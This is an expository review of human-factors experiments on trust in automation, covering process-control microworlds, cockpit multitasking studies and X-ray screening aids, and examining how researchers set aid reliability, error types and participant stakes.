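Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop as trust between people is supposed to, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and only later on faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. Muir and Moray found the reverse, with ratings of faith best predicting overall trust at the start, ratings of dependability later, and ratings of predictability last. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, took that failure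 to replicate as a reason for further attempts. The replication had only nine participants, and the three ratings rise and fall together, so it can't establish a different order, but it casts doubt on the one Muir and Moray found.

Jieun Lee's participants also used the automatic pump far more than those in the original study (63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67%). Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since Muir and Moray ran their study around 1989, or that the difficulty of manual control undermined the students' confidence. The gap may also come from the kind of hidden difference between microworlds that Funke worried about, even though Lee was deliberately copying the original. Lee did not have all of the original settings and chose a default pump rate of 20 litres per second, although a picture of the original display shows 80.

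The replication found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and use of the automatic pump, whereas Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation. But Lee calculated it from 324 runs by only nine people, of whom three always used manual control and three always used the automatic pump. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect stable differences between people, so it is weak evidence that the same person changes mode when their trust falls.

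### Following the same operators through a fault

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changed from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control, and that they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each of 60 trials. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), a pump failed on a single trial one day and on every trial another day.

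Trust rose a little while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40. It then partly recovered, even while the continuous fault went on, but it did not return to its earlier level. Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation. Leaving out the terms for pump faults, it is:

Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t−1) + A₁ · Performance(t) + A₁ · φ₂ · Performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Performance is the plant's output, and φ₁, φ₂ and A₁ are numbers the researchers estimate from the data. The first term makes changes in trust persist across trials. If φ₁ were 0.5, half of a sudden loss of trust would remain after one trial and a quarter after two, provided nothing else changed. A before-and-after comparison would not show this gradual recovery.

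The experiment also led Lee and Moray to suspect that operators weigh their trust in the automatic controller against confidence in their own manual control. In 1994 they reported a test of this idea, based on John Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which describes four experiments on the plant. Operators tended to give control to the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to keep control when it did not. A model that combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's own bias toward manual or automatic control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of automation, depending on the controller. The result held in another experiment with different faults, in which operators' biases also matched their general attitudes to automation.

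These figures are high for research on trust, but they partly reflect habit. The model also included whether an operator had used the automation before, and the previous mode predicts the next one well when people seldom switch.

Self-confidence made no detectable difference in Drzakowski's X-ray task. One reason may be that students gave up no control when they turned on the weapon detector. An operator who switches a pump to automatic stops controlling it, and so has more reason to consider their own skill.

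### Choosing a mode after a fault

Operators did not always choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, or manual control when the reverse was true. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) explains this by proposing that operators switch modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence exceeds a threshold.

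In their model, beliefs about how well the automation is working gradually change trust:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × estimated capability of the automation

Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's estimate of their own manual control. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, so old trust and new evidence count equally, and set the threshold at 0.27. They also include random variation, which the example below leaves out.

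In this example, an operator starts with full trust in an automatic pump (1.00) and a self-confidence of 0.60, which stays constant. A fault cuts the pump's capability to 0.20 for three steps, and a repair then restores it to 1.00. The operator can see the pump's true condition throughout. After the first step of the fault, trust is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. Trust after each later step is calculated in the same way. Apart from s and the threshold, the numbers are invented.

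| Step | Pump | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Working | 1.00 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 0.60 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 0.40 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | Faulty | 0.30 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | Repaired | 0.65 | +0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | Repaired | 0.83 | +0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | Repaired | 0.91 | +0.31 | Automatic |

At step 2 the operator has more confidence in manual control than in the pump but leaves the pump on automatic. At steps 4 and 5 the operator trusts the pump more than manual control but keeps running it by hand. An experimenter who predicted the mode only from which number was larger would be wrong at all three steps.

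Gao and Lee compared their model with data from a later version of the plant, which pasteurised orange juice. Twenty-four people ran it for 38 four-minute trials over three days. In the last ten trials of the second and third days, steadily worsening faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on the other. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Gao and Lee fitted some of its settings to these same data, so although the model can describe the behaviour, these figures do not show that it could have predicted it.

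Changing one setting at a time is more informative. In one condition, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial. Making trust respond immediately to the latest evidence reduced the fit only to 77%. Operators' choices of mode are therefore good evidence that people are reluctant to switch, but they show little about whether trust changes slowly. The evidence for that comes mainly from operators' ratings.

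### Several cockpit tasks at once

If people watch trusted automation less, as the plant experiments suggest, they may be slow to notice when it fails. John Lee's fourth experiment found the same link between trust and monitoring, with operators checking untrusted controllers more often. Researchers have studied the consequences with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA desktop simulation of the kinds of work pilots do in a cockpit.

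A participant keeps a drifting marker on a target while moving fuel between tanks to hold them at the right level and watching a set of gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine can take over the gauges, but it sometimes misses a malfunction. The participant is supposed to notice and step in, but the marker keeps drifting while they check the gauges.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do this for four 30-minute sessions. They defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected (its hit rate, not its overall accuracy). Reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

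After about 20 minutes with the automation, people were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if its reliability alternated. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made participants complacent.

The alternating routine probably had bad spells often enough to remind people to check it. The comparison between constant and alternating reliability is convincing because both groups had the same other work to do. The word "complacent" is more debatable, because it implies that participants checked the gauges less than they should have, and a low detection rate alone doesn't show that. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and the routine was already handling many of the malfunctions. We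 would need to know how often people looked at the gauges, and how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a drifting marker, to call the neglect a mistake.

The questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed to measure people's potential for complacency is a poor guide to who will miss automation failures, though some researchers expected personality to explain this. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers only 18.7%, even though a high score is meant to indicate more potential for complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, describes a later NASA study in which 40 students did the same three kinds of task and high scorers monitored the automation worse.

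### Gains and costs compared with bag screening

The cockpit tasks show most clearly that a continuous world can add competing work. Parasuraman and colleagues found poor monitoring only when people had other work, so a study in which people only watched the gauges would have found no problem. Drzakowski's students had no competing work, but a second task can supply it without a full process plant. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a moving marker. About 35% used an automated aid for the sorting under normal conditions and 50% under high workload.

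In a continuous microworld, an operator can also switch a pump to automatic for a while to find out whether it works. Gao and Lee point out that people can observe some automation without relying on it, such as a radar that air traffic controllers can watch without accepting its information. Other automation, such as a photocopier's sorting function, has to be used before anyone can tell how good it is. If a fault leads an operator to switch from this kind of automation to manual control, the operator may never learn that the fault has gone, so disuse can continue long afterward. Gao and Lee's data could not show this well because every trial began in automatic mode, which let operators see again how the controller was performing.

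Likewise, students saw the results of Drzakowski's optional detector only when they turned it on. But trying it on one bag took five seconds and had no effect on the next bag, whereas a failed trial of an automatic pump can leave the operator with a nearly empty vat.

That is also why the plant is better suited to studying recovery from failure. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that taking over from a failed system requires both the manual skill to stabilise the process and the reasoning skill to diagnose the fault. A screener who doubts an alert can search the bag, but an operator who doubts a pump has to keep the milk at the right temperature while working out what is wrong, and may take over too late or not at all. In Riley's follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

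This freedom also means that participants create different histories for themselves. Two operators may begin with identical plants, but one switches to manual after the first fault and sees no more automatic errors, while the other stays on automatic and sees many. If their trust differs an hour later, the cause could be their original attitudes, what they saw, or how they handled the plant. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups that started with different faults, but it does not separate the causes of what happens afterwards within each group. Researchers have to do that statistically, with models like Lee and Moray's. Drzakowski could avoid much of this problem by turning the detector on for every bag.

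Excluding participants who crash the plant can also bias the results. Jieun Lee removed the three students who had emptied the vat. They made up a quarter of the participants and had coped worst, so any conclusion about how people handle faults applies only to those who handled them well enough to keep the plant running.

Failures are also scarcer. Lee and Moray's 60 trials contained one brief pump fault and one continuous fault, so the researchers had only two chances to see each operator's trust fall. A student who screens 100 bags with Drzakowski's better detector sees about 15 separate errors in 20 minutes. An experimenter could add more faults to the plant, but operators would then come to expect them, and each new fault would begin before they had recovered from the last.

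Long training also limits how many people a study can include. Drzakowski's 253 students needed only a few minutes of training, whereas Jieun Lee trained twelve people for at least eight sessions each and analysed nine of them. A sample that small can be enough to detect a large drop in trust after a fault, because each operator's trust is compared with their own earlier trust, but it is far too small to show which kinds of people are likely to trust the automation in the first place.

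## How the reliability of the automation is set and varied

In most of these experiments, the experimenter scripts the aid's verdicts, and the aid detects nothing itself. In a baggage-screening task, for example, the experimenter knows which bags contain weapons and decides which verdict, right or wrong, the computer will display with each one. This makes it easy to produce an aid that is right 85% of the time. But two aids with that same accuracy can behave very differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

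### Building a schedule of errors

An experimenter scripts an aid by choosing the prevalence of targets, the aid's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. These determine how many images with and without a target the aid judges correctly. Xin Zhou's 2026 subway experiment, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives a complete schedule. In it, 30 of every 100 images contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or scissors. The aid was as accurate on images with a forbidden item as on images without one, and Zhou compared three levels of overall accuracy.

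| Per 100 images | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item present, aid shows "Danger" | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| Item present, aid shows "Safe" | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| No item, aid shows "Danger" | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| No item, aid shows "Safe" | 49 | 56 | 63 |
| Aid's sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.56 |
| Share of "Danger" verdicts that are right | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Share of "Safe" verdicts that are right | 84% | 90% | 95% |

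The last two rows follow from the counts above them. Even with the 80% accurate aid, more than a third of the "Danger" verdicts are wrong, because harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones and so account for more of the errors.

The experimenter then has to decide which images the detector will get wrong. Drzakowski let the computer choose them at random, so the accuracy of the detector described as 85% accurate varied from student to student. Over 100 bags, roughly one student in five would by chance get a detector that was right on 80 bags or fewer, or on 90 or more. Drzakowski suspected that this had distorted one result. Among students with the better detector, those who corrected it more often scored slightly fewer points, perhaps because their detector made more errors.

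A fixed quota avoids this problem. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners on 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Their simulated detector looked only for explosives, and it flagged exactly 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. The researchers placed the alarms by hand, with help from two former screeners, to make them realistic. However, if everyone sees the same errors on the same images, the result may depend on those images.

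### How often an alarm is right

Someone who sees an alarm needs to know how likely that alarm is to be correct, which is the aid's positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then correct alarms occur on p × H of all bags and false alarms on (1 − p) × F. Therefore:

positive predictive value = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The table applies this formula to Drzakowski's two detectors, assuming that each was equally accurate on bags with and without weapons. The last column shows the results for the better detector when only one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon.

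| | 85% accurate, 30% prevalence | 65% accurate, 30% prevalence | 85% accurate, 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Bags with a weapon | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 255 | 195 | 85 |
| False alarms | 105 | 245 | 14,985 |
| Positive predictive value | 71% | 44% | 0.6% |

More than half of the poorer detector's alerts were false, so students had good reason to doubt them. The better detector's alerts were usually right, but only because weapons were so common in the experiment.

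The same calculation is easier to follow in odds, because an alarm simply multiplies the odds that a bag contains a weapon by H/F. For the better detector, H/F is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. At 30% prevalence, the odds start at 3 to 7, and an alarm raises them to 17 to 7. At one weapon in 1,000 bags, the odds start much lower, at 1 to 999, so the same evidence raises them only to 5.7 to 999.

Experimenters make weapons common because they need enough of them to calculate a hit rate. As a result, participants get used to alarms that are often correct. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon, a detector with the same hit rate would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 2,850 harmless bags for 71% of its alarms to be correct.

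About 1–2% of bags at airport checkpoints contain simulated explosives, which the authorities use to test screeners, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre on security screening. At that rate, if a detector catches 86% of explosives and raises false alarms on 20% of other bags, as is typical of the equipment CASRA describes, only 4–8% of its alarms are correct (its predictive value). *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, which concerns American military and homeland security equipment, also warns that a detector can perform well in testing and still raise frequent false alarms in operation. It recommends combining such detectors in tiers that perform better than any one of them alone.

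### Accuracy, sensitivity and predictive value

An aid can score well on accuracy and badly on predictive value, so researchers need to know which measure people respond to. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this with 122 professional airport screeners. The screeners looked for guns, knives, bombs and bare explosives in a simulated task while an explosives detector drew red frames around suspicious areas.

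The researchers compared three detectors. One resembled multi-view equipment then in use at airports. Another raised far fewer false alarms but also caught fewer explosives. The third simulated switching on the standard detector for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk, which cut its hit and false-alarm rates to about a quarter of their usual values. The table combines CASRA's figures with two rows calculated from them. The accuracy row assumes that about 9% of the bags contained explosives, as the predictive values imply.

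| | Standard | Few false alarms | On for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Overall accuracy (calculated) | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Alarms that screeners followed | 28% | 48% | 32% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Most bags contain no explosives, so a detector that misses four-fifths of explosives scores higher than the standard detector, which catches most of them but raises more false alarms.

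The detectors helped more when they were more sensitive and the target was harder to recognise. Screeners are trained to recognise the wires, detonator and power source of a bomb, and they found 79–88% of bombs whichever detector they had. They were less confident about bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic lump, and here the two detectors with the higher d′ helped them considerably.

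Screeners followed a larger share of alarms when the detector's predictive value (the share of its alarms that were correct) was higher. They followed a similar share with the standard and part-time detectors, which have the same predictive value but very different d′, and a larger share with the detector that gave few false alarms. CASRA points out that the share of alarms screeners followed was almost the same as the share that were correct.

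That match is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because a screener who ignored the detector and judged every bag correctly would also agree with 50% of one detector's alarms and 30% of the others'. Better evidence is that screeners dismissed about half of the standard detector's correct alarms on bare explosives, and so found fewer bare explosives than the detector alone would have. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. Screeners still followed more of the correct alarms than the false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms, and their own false-alarm rate was about the same with all three detectors.

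The experiment also shows why researchers cannot vary "reliability" alone. Once prevalence is fixed, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate determine accuracy, d′, criterion and predictive value. Changing one of these while holding another constant changes something else. For example, the standard detector and the one with few false alarms have the same d′ but differ in criterion, accuracy and predictive value. The 2020 experiment is a good reason to report d′ and predictive value instead of accuracy alone, but three detectors are too few to establish that predictive value was what made screeners follow an alarm.

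### Misses, false alarms and alarms in the wrong place

An aid that is right on 85 of 100 bags makes 15 errors, and the experimenter can choose what kind. If 30 of the bags contain weapons and all 15 errors are misses, the aid catches only half of the weapons, but every alarm is correct. Participants should then trust its alarms and check the bags it does not flag. If all 15 errors are false alarms, the aid catches every weapon, but a third of its alarms are wrong. Participants should then check its alarms and can safely clear the bags it does not flag.

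The kind of error also affects how carefully people appear to check. On Drzakowski's easy images, students were more likely to correct the detector when it missed a weapon than when it raised a false alarm. On harder images there was no significant difference. This is probably because students can see at once that "SAFE" is wrong when a gun is in plain view, but to reject an alert they have to be satisfied that nothing is hidden in the bag. Participants would therefore appear more careful in an experiment that scripted mostly misses on easy images than in one that scripted mostly false alarms.

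An aid that marks a location can also make a miscue, an alarm on a harmless object in a bag that has a real target somewhere else. The 2025 experiment with exact quotas examined miscues. It tested 112 screeners and analysed data from 99. All three groups had a detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. For one group, the 32 wrong alarms fell on bags with no prohibited items. For another, they fell on bags with a gun or a knife. The third group had 16 of each kind.

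Miscues raised the share of knives that screeners missed by about eight percentage points, probably because screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked object. For guns, which are easier to see, the group with only miscues did not differ significantly from the group with none. Miscues did not affect trust ratings, which averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale in every group, so the ratings did not reveal an error pattern that affected safety.

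Under this schedule, every one of the 80 bags flagged in the miscue-only group contained something prohibited, either a bomb in the marked area or a gun or knife elsewhere. A screener who noticed this could have treated a doubtful alarm as a reason to search the rest of the bag, and Huegli and colleagues think some did. The group still found fewer knives than screeners whose false alarms gave no clue to what else was in the bag, which makes the result more convincing. A real detector's errors would not be so informative, and the mixed group, which also missed more knives, is closer to normal working conditions.

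### Errors that are easy or hard to catch

Two false alarms that count equally in the schedule can look very different to a participant. A red frame around a pen that resembles a knife is an understandable mistake, but a frame around a pair of socks makes the aid seem incompetent. In experiments from 2004 and 2006, Madhavan and colleagues found that people whose aid had missed several obvious targets came to trust their own ability more than the aid's, even on difficult displays where the aid was right. They also became more willing to say that a target was present, but no better at detecting one.

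Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, directly varied how plausible the automation's mistakes were. For each of 128 harmless bags, they chose one object that looked something like a weapon and one that did not. In a pilot study, 38 people rated how plausible each marked object was as a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausible objects averaged 0.40 and the implausible ones 0.25. The difference was statistically clear, but both averages were in the lower half of the scale, so even the "plausible" mistakes were not very convincing.

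In the main experiment, 120 psychology students screened 256 bags with an aid whose overall accuracy was 72% or 91%. Misses and false alarms were equally common, so the 72% aid raised 36 false alarms and the 91% aid raised 12. Students with the more accurate aid therefore had far fewer chances to notice whether its mistakes were plausible.

According to the abstract, participants performed worse and complied with the aid more when the marked objects were implausible. But the abstract ends with a recommendation for training to reduce "the negative effect of plausible cues", and the researchers had predicted that plausible cues would do more harm. One of the abstract's two statements is probably reversed, so the experiment is better evidence that the plausibility of an error matters than that one kind of error does more harm.

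Drzakowski drew the aid's errors at random, which left their difficulty to chance. An experimenter who sets the difficulty by hand also determines how competent the aid appears, and the resulting errors may not resemble those of real detectors.

### Yes/no verdicts or graded alarms

An aid can also display a confidence level. In the subway experiment, each participant screened 100 images with a yes/no alarm, 100 with a graded alarm and 100 with a system that hid every image it classified as safe. The graded alarm split "Danger" into "Danger" and "Warning", and "Safe" into "Possible safe" and "Safe". Zhou kept the underlying classifications the same, so the graded alarm only added information. The table shows how informative each message was, calculated from Zhou's schedule.

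| Share of images with a forbidden item | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| "Warning" | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| "Possible safe" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| "Safe" | 9% | 5% | 2% |

With the yes/no alarm, participants' sensitivity rose steadily with the aid's accuracy. With the graded alarm, it rose between the 70% and 80% aids and then fell. At 90% accuracy, participants with the graded alarm had an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56, and did significantly worse than with the yes/no alarm. Zhou concludes that designers should use graded alarms for less accurate aids and yes/no alarms for accurate ones.

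The evidence for that advice is thin. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed 18, with only six at each level of accuracy. At 90%, the same six people used both alarms, so differences between groups cannot explain the result, but one or two confused participants could. At 70% and 80%, where graded alarms are supposed to be useful, the two alarms did not differ significantly. Someone who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had the same advice as with the yes/no alarm, so participants must have lost accuracy because of how they handled the extra messages, or by chance.

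Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes people working with the aid look better than they were. The paper does not explain why the other two participants are missing. The separate abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports a significant overall difference between the yes/no and graded alarms that the full paper does not mention.

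Zhou also reports that participants using the yes/no alarm did about 70% better than the least accurate aid would have done alone. That aid had a d′ of 1.05, so the participants reached about 1.8. But Zhou estimates that most of them would have reached about 2 with no aid. If so, the aid did not help them and may have made them slightly worse. The experiment had no unaided group to test this.

At 70% accuracy, the system that hid "safe" images would hide nine of every 30 forbidden items, and participants called it unacceptable in interviews. At 90% it would hide three, and they rated it highest. But only one of the 15 comparisons of trust ratings was statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

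### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Zhou told participants how accurate their aid was. Huegli and colleagues told screeners the detector's hit and false-alarm rates and then gave them 66 practice images with feedback, so they could see what those rates meant. Chavaillaz and colleagues told students only that the aid might sometimes be wrong, and gave feedback on 32 practice images but not on the main task.

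If the experimenter tells participants how reliable the aid is, they all start with the same belief, but their behaviour may reflect the number they read rather than what the aid does. If the experimenter says nothing, participants have to learn the aid's reliability from experience, and they can recognise its errors only if they get feedback or are confident in their own judgement. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes only about three errors in 32 practice images, which is too few to distinguish it from one that is right 80% of the time.

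The kind of reliability information people get also affects how they use the automation. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 people kept a drifting marker on target while looking for threats in photographs from drones. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from the marker. An imperfect detector warned them of threats. The researchers compared telling people the detector's overall accuracy, its predictive values, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of threat-free cases in which it stays silent). People told the overall accuracy or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those told the hit and correct rejection rates.

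The likely reason is that a hit rate is the chance of an alarm if there is a threat, whereas someone who has just heard an alarm wants to know the chance that there is a threat. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport detector that is right 95% of the time, both on bags with threats and on bags without them. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are correct. To work that out from the hit rate, an operator has to know how common threats are and apply the formula for predictive value, which few people do well even without a second task.

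When participants are told that an aid has "a 95% hit rate" and follow too many of its alarms, they may trust it too much, or they may have misunderstood the number. The wording can also matter. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues in which people accepted an aid's "no target" verdicts less often when the instructions stressed that it was right 80% of the time than when they stressed that it failed 20% of the time. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and it is a good reason to keep the wording identical across groups.

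### Reliability that rises or falls

Experiments that hold an aid's accuracy fixed can show how people treat a good or a bad aid. To study whether people notice when a good aid becomes a bad one, the experimenter has to change its accuracy during the session. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) describes an experiment in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability changed. The experiment examined whose trust would follow changes in reliability, which researchers call calibration.

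Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than others did, both when the aid improved and when it got worse. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed was causing the errors. The researchers recommend encouraging people to attribute errors to factors outside the automation, because this helps them understand when it will be less reliable.

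An instruction sheet that explains the aid's errors, perhaps by mentioning cluttered bags, may affect trust as much as the errors do, but it does not necessarily improve performance. Chavaillaz and colleagues told half of their students why the aid might mistake a harmless object for a weapon. Those students took longer to decide than the others but did not detect more weapons.

The result also means that a group's average may not show how its members differ. If half of the group adjusts its trust strongly and the other half hardly at all, the average will change moderately, even though few members change their trust by a moderate amount.

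In a 2015 experiment separate from the one with two advisers, Merritt, Lee and colleagues changed an aid's accuracy from block to block. It rose from 80% to 85%, 90% and then 95% for some participants, and fell through the same levels for others. They found that how closely people's trust followed these changes had little to do with their performance on the task or how many of the aid's failures they caught. This challenges the common assumption that well-calibrated trust leads to good performance.

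The range of accuracy may partly explain this. Over 50 bags, an aid makes ten errors at 80% accuracy and seven or eight at 85%, and that difference is easy to miss. A participant who would be right less than 80% of the time alone does better by following the aid than by ignoring it at all four levels, so failing to notice the changes would hurt performance little. Calibration should matter more when the aid's accuracy moves from above the participant's own to below it.

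The Dalhousie colour experiments used a much wider range, from 50% to 100%, and trust still did not follow accuracy consistently. But in those designs, each level of accuracy comes with a different history. Participants using an 80% accurate aid have seen it improve if it was 70% accurate before, or decline if it was 90% accurate. They may also be more practised or more tired by the time they reach the later levels. Merritt and Lee's group and the Dalhousie researchers ran the sequence in both directions, which at least shows whether this history matters.

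Even when reliability levels are presented in random order, trust at one level can depend on the level before it. Yu and colleagues (2017) began with a perfect aid and then presented 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy in random order, in blocks of 30 trials. Trust fell steadily only in the 70% block. Some participants went straight from the perfect aid to the 70% one, so the decline may be partly due to the size of the drop in accuracy.

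### When several features change together

In a 2005 thesis, Drzakowski tried to make some students trust the detector and others distrust it by changing its accuracy, breakdowns, stated consistency and progress messages together. The effects of these features are therefore confounded, even with random assignment, because every student who got the lower accuracy also got the other changes.

The breakdowns also make the gap in accuracy larger than it looks. If the poorer detector's 65% accuracy applied only to the three-quarters of bags that it scanned, students got a correct result for about 49% of the bags they turned it on for, compared with 85% for the other group.

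The results of the trust questionnaire were also hard to interpret. It had separate questions about competence, predictability, dependability and other supposed components of trust, but 34 of its 36 items measured much the same thing. People may have one general feeling of trust towards a machine, but Drzakowski recognised that the students had little chance to show that they distinguished competence from predictability, because every detector was good at both or bad at both.

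Drzakowski seems to have swapped the labels on the two trust averages, which are given as 2.73 for the group with the better detector and 3.08 for the group with the poorer one. The positive correlation reported with them does not prove a swap, because its meaning depends on which group Drzakowski coded with the higher number.

In another analysis in the thesis, a positive correlation between condition and points means that students with the better detector scored more. If Drzakowski used the same coding throughout, students with the better detector also trusted it more, and the labels on the two averages are swapped. The faith ratings in the same table are reversed in the same way, which suggests mislabelled rows rather than a single mistyped number. Only the original data could confirm this, but the link between trust and use doesn't depend on these labels, because it is based on students'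 own ratings.

Changing all four features together was a sensible way to produce a difference in trust, but it doesn't show which features caused the difference. Drzakowski could have varied them independently, which would have made 16 versions of the detector. That would not have required 16 times as many students, because each feature could still have been tested by comparing half the students with the other half. But each feature alone would probably have had a small effect. All four together moved trust by 0.59 standard deviations. If each contributed a quarter of that, its effect would be about 0.15, and a sample of 253 students can reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 or more.

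A smaller version of the independent design is more practical. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had people check a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right either 67% or 84% of the time, and it explained its confidence in either terse, robotic language or natural language. Each of the 12 participants worked with all four combinations on separate days, without being told the accuracy. This design separates the effect of accuracy from that of the explanations and allows each person to be compared with themselves. But the researchers also varied whether the system's stated confidence matched its accuracy, which adds a third influence on trust to an experiment with only 12 people.

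## How stakes are created without real danger

A student who misses a knife in a simulated suitcase harms nobody. Unless the experimenter attaches a penalty to the mistake, the student has little reason to check an aid's advice, even when it looks doubtful. Lee and See's definition of trust also requires vulnerability, which someone with nothing to lose hardly has. Experimenters therefore have to create stakes, meaning something that participants, or supposedly other people, can gain or lose through a participant's decision.

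### Earned stakes and imagined stakes

Some stakes change what participants get. An experimenter can pay for correct decisions, award a prize to the best performer, or make poor performers stay longer. Time pressure also works this way if participants lose points for slow work. Other stakes are only imagined. The experimenter may tell a cover story in which soldiers die if a convoy takes the wrong road, but participants get the same course credit whichever road they choose. Virtual reality adds sensation to the story, so people who know they are on a laboratory floor still see a long drop beneath them.

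When participants' earnings depend on their decisions, the experimenter knows how much is at stake and can calculate which decision earns the most. Nobody can calculate this for stakes that participants only imagine, so it is hard to say how much checking those stakes justify.

Some experimenters threaten a consequence that they never carry out. Participants who believe the threat have the same reason to be careful as if it were true. The stake can also be somebody else's money. In a 2004 arithmetic experiment, Beilock and colleagues offered pairs of people a reward if both improved, and told each person that their partner had already improved, so failing would also lose the partner's reward.

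### What the X-ray points reward

Drzakowski's X-ray task combined points, a clock and a cash prize. The time penalty stood in for the queue of impatient passengers at a real checkpoint.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Finding a weapon | +100 |
| Missing a weapon | −100 |
| Correctly clearing a bag | +25 |
| Searching a harmless bag | −25 |
| Each minute that passes | −10 |

These numbers imply a best rule for searching. Suppose a student thinks that the chance of a weapon in a bag is p. The average results of the two choices are:

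search: 100p − 25(1 − p) = 125p − 25

clear: 25(1 − p) − 100p = 25 − 125p

Searching is better when 125p − 25 is larger than 25 − 125p, which is when p is above 0.2. The student should search any bag with more than a 20% chance of containing a weapon, even though most searches of bags near that threshold will find nothing. Since 30% of the bags contained a weapon, a student who knew nothing about a particular bag should search it.

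Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general formula for the best criterion, which combines prevalence with the value of each outcome:

β = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [(correct clear − needless search) / (weapon found − weapon missed)]

For the X-ray task, the threshold likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (50/200), or about 0.58. The student should search if what they see is at least 0.58 times as likely to come from a bag with a weapon as from one without. This rule is equivalent to the 20% threshold, but stated in terms of the evidence in the picture.

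The points also show how much the detector's advice was worth. If the better detector was right on 85% of bags with weapons and 85% of bags without, a student who always followed it would earn an average of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 70 points on a bag with a weapon and 0.85 × 25 − 0.15 × 25 = 17.5 points on a harmless one. With weapons in 30% of bags, the overall average would be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 17.5 = 33.25 points per bag. The table compares this with other simple strategies but doesn't account for time or the poorer detector's breakdowns.

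| Strategy | Average points per bag |
|---|---|
| Make every decision correctly | 47.50 |
| Follow the 85% accurate detector | 33.25 |
| Follow the 65% accurate detector | 14.25 |
| Search every bag | 12.50 |
| Clear every bag | −12.50 |

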